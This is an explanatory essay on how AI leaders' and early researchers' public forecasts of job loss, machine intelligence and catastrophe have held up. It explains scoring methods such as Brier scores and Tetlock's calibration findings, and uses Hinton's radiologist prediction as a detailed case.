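# How AI leaders' predictions of catastrophe and economic disruption have fared, and whether they take them back

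## How a public prediction is scored, and what counts as a walk-back

AI developers and researchers have for decades made public predictions about how AI will affect jobs, wages, the owners of capital and human survival. In July 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience of bankers that "entire classes of jobs will go away", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). In May 2026 he told another banking audience that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

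The two remarks match only loosely as a forecast and an admission that it failed. In July 2025 Altman gave no date or number, began his answer with "no one knows what happens next", and added that new classes of jobs would come. In May 2026 he gave up an expectation about what would have happened to one group of workers "by now", but his July 2025 answer had mentioned neither that group nor that time. Anyone judging how such predictions have fared therefore has to establish what the speaker predicted, by when and how firmly, before asking whether the speaker took it back.

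### Capability, adoption and impact

Arguments about who was right on AI often mix three kinds of forecast. A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do. An adoption forecast is about how widely and quickly people will use them. An impact forecast is about the effects on jobs, wages, profits or safety.

Altman made all three kinds of claim in one answer about customer support at the 2025 conference. He said an AI agent "can do everything that any customer support agent at that company could do", which is a claim about present capability. He also said callers are "going to be talking to an AI", which is a claim about adoption, and gave customer support as an example of an area of work that is "totally, totally gone", which is a claim about impact.

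A single sentence can also contain all three. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that year that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. For that to happen, AI systems have to become able to do the work, employers have to buy them and reorganize work around them, and employers then have to cut the jobs instead of giving junior staff other work. The later steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

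Altman gave two examples of this at the same conference. He said ChatGPT was better at diagnosis than most doctors, yet people still go to doctors. He also said programmers had become ten times more productive, while their salaries in Silicon Valley were rising fast. A capability forecast can come true in full while the impact forecast built on it fails. Altman described his own record this way in 2026, saying he had been "roughly right" on the technology but "pretty wrong" on society and the economy.

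### What makes a statement scorable

Scoring a prediction requires a test (an observation that would settle it) and a date. A prediction's resolution is the point at which the test and the date allow a verdict. A prediction whose deadline has not passed is open, neither failed nor confirmed. Without a stated probability, a judge can still mark a prediction right or wrong, but can't tell a confident mistake from a hedged one.

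Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) contains predictions that vary in how easily they can be scored. Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. Both claims give a year, but they are hard to test because he did not say what would count as a novel insight or how many robots it would take. By writing "likely", he did at least commit to more than an even chance. The essay also mentions "whole classes of jobs going away" without giving a year or listing the classes, so it is hard to see what could show that claim to be false.

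A few words can make a prediction hard or impossible to prove wrong. "Could" is compatible with every outcome, because something that didn't happen still could have. "Up to half of all jobs" sets only a maximum, so a loss of 3% would satisfy it and only a loss above half would prove it wrong. "One to five years" can't be proved wrong until the end of year five, though many listeners will remember the "one".

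Amodei also warned, when unemployment was about 4%, that it could rise to between 10% and 20%. If the rate is 8% in the middle of 2030, it will have doubled but still be below that range. The wording is vague enough that a critic could reasonably call the forecast a miss, a sympathiser could reasonably call it a good warning, and Amodei could fairly point out that he only said "could".

News reports also drop the qualifications from predictions. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave Amodei's claim as 50% of white-collar jobs, omitting "entry-level", which makes the claim far bigger. The Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns AI will wipe entire job categories off the map* omits the uncertainty Altman began with. Scoring speakers fairly means using their own words, taken from the transcript wherever there is one.

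### Brier scores and calibration

For forecasters who do give probabilities, a standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. If the event does happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.25. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 would therefore have scored better by answering 50% every time.

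Squaring the error encourages forecasters to state what they believe. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from chance in the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the lowest average score when their beliefs are accurate and they report them honestly.

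Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts, said that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. With those two numbers, the formula gives an average score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every question. An expert who had said 70% on the same questions would have averaged 0.21.

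One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Someone who says 90% expects to be wrong one time in ten, and the miss on record may be that one. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss three or more of ten such forecasts about 7% of the time. Telling good calibration from bad takes dozens of resolved forecasts that are reasonably independent of each other. Independence is a problem for AI forecasts because one person's predictions about coding, hiring and unemployment may all depend on the same guess about how fast the models improve, so ten of them may carry little more information than two.

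Weather forecasters are among the best calibrated of all professions, according to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, and they got there by making explicit predictions and revising them after clear, prompt feedback. A chief executive with one large prediction and a five-year deadline gets very little of that. (A stated chance of human extinction is worse still, since nobody would be around to score the outcome that confirmed it.)

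### Six responses to a failing prediction

When a prediction's deadline passes, or evidence turns against the prediction before then, the speaker can respond in several ways. Each response is judged by the speaker's own words.

- Retraction: the speaker says that the prediction was wrong.
- Date shift: the speaker makes the same prediction with a later deadline.
- Reinterpretation: the speaker says that the prediction meant something narrower than, or different from, what people heard.
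- Change of emphasis: the speaker talks about some other consequence, and neither repeats nor withdraws the old claim.
- Silence: the speaker goes on discussing AI in public and never returns to the prediction.
- Repetition: the speaker makes the same prediction again, as strongly as before and with no later date.

A walk-back is a later public statement that withdraws or weakens an earlier prediction. Retractions, date shifts and reinterpretations that shrink the claim all count, but silence and repetition don't. A speaker can walk back a prediction before its outcome is known, and the prediction may still come true.

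A change of emphasis is hard to classify, and reporters tend to describe it as an admission of error. Rogelberg described both Altman and Amodei as admitting that they were wrong. Altman did admit it. Amodei is quoted as saying that once AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which then expands to fill their time. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier forecast that half of all entry-level jobs would be lost. But he doesn't say in the quote that the forecast was mistaken, so on that evidence alone it counts as a change of emphasis.

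### How Tetlock's experts took being wrong

Excuses for failed forecasts are much older than AI, and Tetlock has counted them. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on a project in which 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism made forecasts over some 20 years. WNYC Studios put the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while Gardner and Tetlock put it at some 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each possible answer to a question separately. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that each question had three possible outcomes (a government might lose ground, hold it or gain it at the next election) and that the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives the larger figure as 82,361 "probability estimates", and a third of that is about 27,500, close to the smaller figure.

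The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a mechanical rule that always predicted more of the same. Others, including undergraduates, did worse than the experts, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so the common summary that "experts know nothing" is too strong. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Tackling Tetlock*, objects that Tetlock left out questions experts would have found too easy, and so measured them only where they were weakest. That objection is fair for experts in general, but it is a weaker defense of predictions about AI's effect on employment, which is as hard and controversial a question as any in the study.

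Tetlock grouped forecasters by style of thinking, using two names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain everything by one big idea and speak with great confidence, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt themselves. The foxes forecast better. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment* also reports how far each group changed its beliefs after learning the outcome, compared with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for how far new evidence should move a belief. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct one, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

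LeCompte lists seven defences that the experts used. Three of them come up constantly in arguments about AI: that the forecast was right but the timing was off, that the event very nearly happened, and that the error was "the right mistake" given the stakes. The other four are that the test was flawed, that an unlikely outside shock intervened, that the future is hopelessly unpredictable, and that the forecaster had bad luck. Tetlock's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq using several of these at once after no weapons of mass destruction were found. Some asked for patience, while others conceded the error but maintained that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the safer mistake.

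Any of these defences may be true in a given case, and predicted events do sometimes happen late. Tetlock therefore tried giving the experts partial credit for near misses, but only implausibly large credits raised the hedgehogs' scores to the foxes' level. He also found that experts who claimed near misses for themselves did not accept the same excuse from their rivals. When an AI forecaster blames bad timing, readers can check whether the forecaster accepts that excuse from people who predicted the opposite.

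The popular claim that famous experts make worse predictions goes further than the evidence. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* repeats a reviewer's summary that the better known the experts are, the less reliable their guesses. In *Everybody's an Expert*, that reviewer, Menand, quotes a narrower claim from Tetlock, that experts in demand were "more overconfident" than obscure ones. The correlations behind this are modest. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, Tetlock found that balanced thinkers were less overconfident (0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Tetlock also thought that cause ran both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek attention.

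So a forecaster's fame is a weak reason to discount a forecast, and an even weaker one when the forecast is about AI capabilities, because the head of an AI company has seen systems that the public hasn't. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics and economics, and the AI forecasts most like theirs are those about AI's impact.

### Remembered misses, and warnings meant to fail

The predictions people argue about are an unrepresentative sample of those made, because reporters quote the bold ones. Critics then collect the bold predictions that failed. Admirers can just as easily collect the ones that came true, because so many pundits predict so much that, as Gardner and Tetlock put it, "a few are bound to be bull's eyes". In a reply to their essay, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita asked for rates of success and failure across forecasters instead of selected examples. For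 AI leaders, that would mean also counting the dull forecasts and the ones nobody disputed.

A bad record doesn't seem to hurt forecasters much. The commentator Pat Buchanan kept his place on television despite getting a D for accuracy from a website that grades pundits, according to Edge. Robin Hanson, an economist who also replied to Gardner and Tetlock, thinks this is because accuracy was never the main job. In his view, leaders forecast partly to inspire people and hold a coalition together, and organisations often prefer managers who promise more than they can deliver. Hanson was writing about managers in general, years before ChatGPT, but his description fits a founder raising money for AI reasonably well.

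Warnings raise a different difficulty, because the person giving one may hope to be wrong. In June 2026 Amodei said he had given his job warnings to help policymakers prepare, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026). Such a warning is what the economist John Cochrane, in the same exchange with Gardner and Tetlock, called a conditional forecast, a claim about what will happen if someone does or doesn't do a certain thing. If governments act and the jobs survive, that outcome doesn't refute a warning about what would happen if they didn't act.

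A speaker may defend a failed prediction by saying that the warning prevented the outcome. LeCompte's list of seven defences does not include this one, though "the right mistake" comes close. The defence can be true, but anyone who has raised a false alarm can use it, so the speaker should be able to name who acted on the warning and show that the action was big enough and early enough to change the result. A prediction can also help cause what it predicts. Cochrane gives the example of a bank run: if people knew that one was coming tomorrow, it would happen today. Similarly, employers who believe that AI will soon do the work of junior staff may stop hiring junior staff before it can. The forecast would then look accurate in the employment figures, even though its claim about what AI can do was still false.

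## Forecasts of mass unemployment and machine takeover, 1949 to 2011

In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), made a forecast gloomier than Amodei's. He wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept its terms. He thought the resulting unemployment would make even the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933. He expected office workers to be affected too, because the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor", a line quoted in The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020).

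In the longer extract on Language Log, Wiener gives a "rough estimate" that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to "come into their own", barring political upheaval or another great war. By that estimate, they should have done so somewhere between 1960 and 1970.

The forecast failed. In a 1965 lecture, Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, the economist Yale Brozen compared job counts with a 1949 prediction of "a decade or more of ruin and despair" by an unnamed mathematician, evidently Wiener. Civilian employment rose from 59 million in 1949 to 71 million in 1965, and factory workers' hourly pay rose more than 40% after inflation. Brozen was arguing against the minimum wage, and population growth accounts for some of the added jobs, so the unemployment rate is a better test. Its annual average stayed below 7% from 1950 to 1970.

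Wiener's forecast was conditional. He expected the depression "unless countermeasures were taken", according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. Congress did start paying for retraining in 1962, but it is hard to believe that the country would otherwise have had a second Great Depression.

Wiener took nothing back. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural", when the overall US rate was about 5%. In 2015, an appreciation of him in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* argued that the trend was at last "turning in his direction". US unemployment then fell to about 3.5% by late 2019.

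### The automation scare of the 1960s

By then many others shared Wiener's worry, and some figures supported it. Commentary's *Automation and the State* cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Optimists answered that nonfarm employment had grown by 4.3 million from 1957 to 1963, but the article attributed part of that growth to government hiring.

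In March 1964 a committee of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers joined to automatic machinery ("cybernation") would produce more and more with fewer workers, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income. They gave no date for the job losses, so their prediction can't be strictly marked right or wrong. But it was a poor guide to the next few years, because unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

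A presidential commission gave the official answer, which was that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2014). The commission was right about the 1960s, but the reassuring side made bad forecasts too. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books that previewed the commission's report, the evidence suggested that no technology still unknown was likely to be important before 1985. Intel began selling the microprocessor in 1971, and by 1985 there were millions of personal computers.

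### Simon's two forecasts, and Leontief's horses

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, is the most quoted of the early optimists about machines. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, he announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) remarks on the extreme changes that such well-informed people expected within about ten years. They expected a computer to become world chess champion in that time, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, about thirty years later than predicted.

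Simon's best-known prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation*. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. As a capability forecast, it failed badly on either date.

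In the essay's next sentence, which people seldom quote, Simon wrote that "economically" people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as handling rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up by doing a task. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or make four repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two and a half reports for each repair, while the person gives up only one, so together they produce more if the person does the repairs.

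Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the predictions in this essay "hold up remarkably well", perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI. So Simon was right about jobs but wrong about what machines would be able to do, the reverse of what Altman said about his own record in 2026. Simon deserves only partial credit for the jobs prediction, because he argued that people would keep working even if machines could do everything, and the machines of 1980 were far too limited to test that.

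Simon scorned the alarm about unemployment. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy* he attacked the "criers of alarm" who were "preaching cybernation and the Triple Revolution". In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he noted that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical advance, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment. He didn't mention or withdraw the twenty-year claim. He defended his forecasts that average income would double every twenty years, from $14,000 in 1986 to $112,000 in 2046. That requires growth of about 3.5% a year. Output per person in the United States has grown at nearer 2%, so Simon was too optimistic about pay, though he was right about jobs.

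Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known case on the other side in 1983. He expected people to lose their place in production as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. Brozen had already listed this comparison among popular fears in 1965, but it shows a gap in Simon's argument. As long as machine time is scarce, comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on. Horses still had tasks at which they were relatively best, but farmers got rid of them because the work no longer covered the cost of feed. Wiener had feared the same for people of average ability, who would have nothing to sell that was "worth anyone's money to buy".

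Leontief gave no deadline, so his forecast can't be proven wrong, but nothing like it had happened by 2011. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 101 million in 1983 to about 140 million in 2011. The unemployment rate fell from 9.6% in 1983 to 4% in 2000, but was about 9% in 2011, after a financial crisis.

### Good, Minsky and the thinking machine

Wiener had also worried that people could lose control of computers. When U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he gave no date but said there was "definitely" a danger if people failed to take a realistic attitude. He attributed the danger to intellectual laziness.

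I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, made several forecasts, which Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. He said the machine would then design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

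Every one of those dates passed without such a machine. The move from 1978 to 1994 is a clear and large date shift, because in eight years the predicted event went from 16 years away to 24. The 1965 version scores best because it claimed only slightly better than even odds, and a miss at those odds worsens a Brier score only a little.

Good did change his mind about whether the machine would save humanity, which matters more than when it would arrive. His 1965 paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in a 1998 autobiographical note, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". If Barrat is right, this retraction was much gloomier than most, since Good still expected the machine to be built.

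Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1967 that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so the forecast had failed by the late 1990s. Minsky's "I am convinced" was also less hedged than Good's wording.

Minsky denied making the more famous prediction attributed to him. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". According to histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview that appeared in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The article's errors give good reason to believe him and not to count the quotation as his prediction. Its author, Brad Darrach, gave Turing's first name as "Ronald", misspelled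 the name of the robot he was profiling, and described it as able to roam the moon for months when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

His memory of what he did believe is less convincing. In the same interview he said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1981 for Minsky holding that view, and the view doesn't fit with his being "convinced" in 1967. McCarthy was more direct. He had reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and in 2006 he said that the field's founding workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

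### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became famous for warning of extinction, at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects his early forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that someone was virtually certain to misuse it. He hoped the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, would come first.

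Some of the dates that critics quote were goals. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, and said he was "not projecting the course of the future". But he did give a forecast in January 2001, after a correspondent on a mailing list recalled that his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked why. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) kept a range of dates up to 2020 and called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

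His main reason was that he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself, on a cluster of networked computers. Another reason was that he had cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of a thousand or more. He reasoned that because brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, the brain uses most of its parallel power on steps that a fast chip could do one after another. All of these dates had passed by the end of 2020.

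Yudkowsky did take back his early predictions. He told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and in a dialogue published years later he described his younger self as "plainly and simply wrong". Garfinkel argues that in these disavowals Yudkowsky explains why he was slow to see that AI could be dangerous, but says little about why his dates were wrong or how that should affect his present confidence.

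Garfinkel also criticized forecasts that hadn't resolved. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to set off an intelligence explosion from "a brain in a box in a basement". Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel added that Hanson had praised a project that now looks like a dead end. He was less careful when he wrote in his main text that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. His footnote gives Yudkowsky's actual reply, which begins by saying that this "doesn't sound right" except at the tail end of the process.

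In the sharpest reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that people who break new ground will always have some bad misses. Most people with clean records never made a big claim. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker's probabilities aren't necessarily trustworthy. He is right, and it matters a great deal whether the chance of everyone dying is 5% or 99%. But a handful of examples that he called "cherry-picked" can't measure anyone's calibration. He later conceded that the post hadn't given enough support for its main claim, about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. He stood by the charge of overconfidence and didn't accept youth as an excuse, because most twenty-year-olds with odd ideas about technology don't found an organization and spend years acting on them.

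### Is AI always twenty years away?

Famous misses are a poor basis for judging a field, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, started from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

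The old joke that AI is always 20 years away has some truth to it. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). There was no support for a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They also found much the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts shared the old errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had come by then, and long-range forecasts were unlikely to meet that condition.

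Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The column they had used apparently recorded how each forecaster reached a date, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. They therefore counted Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the figures using four groups.

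| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general, human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. People who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, so their optimism doesn't show that they were better informed. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. He also made one of the clearer retractions of the period. The database includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, and he says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

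### Were the early forecasts as wild as people remember?

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the field's founders expected such AI within a couple of decades. But he also found that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. The main examples are Simon's twenty-year prediction and the *Life* quotation.

Not everyone in the field was optimistic. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future" and might never arrive. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser thinks it was largely correct, but AI researchers barely answered it. Most early AI papers gave no timeline, so the surviving quotations probably overrepresent the most enthusiastic people.

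The earliest survey, of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, supports that suspicion. Only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The first group was wrong, since no computer had reached that level by 1992. The largest group expected it after 2022, which was a much better guess than any Simon, Good or Minsky had published.

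After about 1973, experts mostly stopped naming dates, many because they had seen earlier predictions fail. The boom of the early 1980s was about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". The database that Armstrong and Sotala used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

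## Radiologists, automated jobs and early danger warnings, 2012 to 2022

Experts went back to naming dates once neural networks began to work. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with deep learning. In this method, a many-layered network learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Hinton later shared a Nobel prize for his work on such networks and became known for estimating the chance of human extinction. But his critics most often cite his prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.

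### Hinton's coyote

Hinton made the prediction in 2016 at a Toronto conference that Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near* has the fullest transcription. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious that within 5 years" deep learning would do better than radiologists. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

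Journalists have quoted that last remark carelessly. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) leaves out the ten years, and *Premature Autopsy* (Wachter) replaces them with an ellipsis. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) changes them to "10 at most", which is firmer than anything Hinton said. Hinton included the same hedge when he repeated the forecast to Mukherjee for *AI versus MD* (2017), so it wasn't a slip of the tongue. It is fairest to read him as very confident in a five-year deadline, which passed in late 2021, but allowing for ten years, which ran out in late 2026.

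In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Gans recalls that nobody on stage pushed back and that he too found the argument compelling. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic work without human help from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an authority on the technology, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers, law and the demand for scans, and he knew no more about those than anyone else in the room.

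### What software could read in 2021, and what it can read now

The five-year forecast failed, even if it was only about reading images. By 2021 software could beat radiologists on narrow tests. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models answer one question about one kind of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. AI did worse in breast screening. Of the systems researchers had tested on past mammograms by 2021, 94% were less accurate than the single radiologist who had originally read the images, and none matched two radiologists working together.

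The ten-year version of the prediction is harder to judge. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* says Hinton was right that doctors now have an AI colleague that "matches or exceeds their performance". By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Some of the newest systems do more than answer a single question about a scan. Aidoc, an imaging software company, has built one that drafts a whole report. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes Aidoc's own study of more than 20,000 cases, in which outside specialists graded reports without knowing which ones had AI help. They found discrepancies likely to matter to the patient in 2.4% of CT reports written with AI and 4.4%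 of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. This is good evidence that radiologists do better with this software than without it, but it doesn't show how well the software would do alone.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European certification for software that reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, with no radiologist looking at them. Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal, so the potential reduction in radiologists' work is large. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the certificate, of 463,094 women, did not test the software working alone. Radiologists in that study chose when to use the AI and still read the images, and they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it.

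General-purpose models have improved quickly on hard cases. In September 2025 the best Google model got 29% of the diagnoses right on a test of difficult scans called Radiology's Last Exam. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the model's successor scored 51% two months later, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. That score is now a year old, and if models have kept improving at that pace, they may already match qualified radiologists on the test.

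Hinton was right about many single tasks by his later deadline. But his prediction plainly meant that software would do better than radiologists across everything they read, and nobody had shown that by then.

### More radiologists, better paid

The forecast about the profession did much worse. The number of practicing radiologists in the United States rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. This was only slightly faster than population growth. The American College of Radiology reports a rise of 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. The Mayo Clinic, a rich and atypical hospital system, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton spoke.

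Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* notes that only about 177 radiologists answered that survey, so the one-year increase could be partly noise. The longer trend is more reliable. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 from a slightly earlier survey, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real gain was about a tenth.

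Hospitals also offered more training places, up from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports another 5% increase in 2026, but fewer applicants. Applicants for diagnostic radiology have fallen 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology program directors. Nearly all the places still fill. In the main diagnostic programs, one place out of 1,129 was empty in 2022, and 25 out of 1,239 in 2026, according to figures in AuntMinnie (2026). Some students may be avoiding the field because of AI, as one Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez she feared, but we can't tell from these numbers why fewer applied.

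If hospitals had stopped training radiologists, as Hinton advised, the first missing class would have been the one finishing in 2022, because training lasts five years or more. At roughly 1,100 people a year, the country would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists, a loss of one in seven, on top of the existing shortage. Acting on his forecast would have done patients serious harm, far more than a wrong forecast about software does.

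### Why hospitals kept hiring

The usual explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and talking to patients. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, which is a fair criticism of such an old study.

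The 36% can't explain growth without a large rise in demand. If software took over all of the reading, a hospital with 100 radiologists would have work for only 64, and would have to do about 56% more scans to keep everyone busy.

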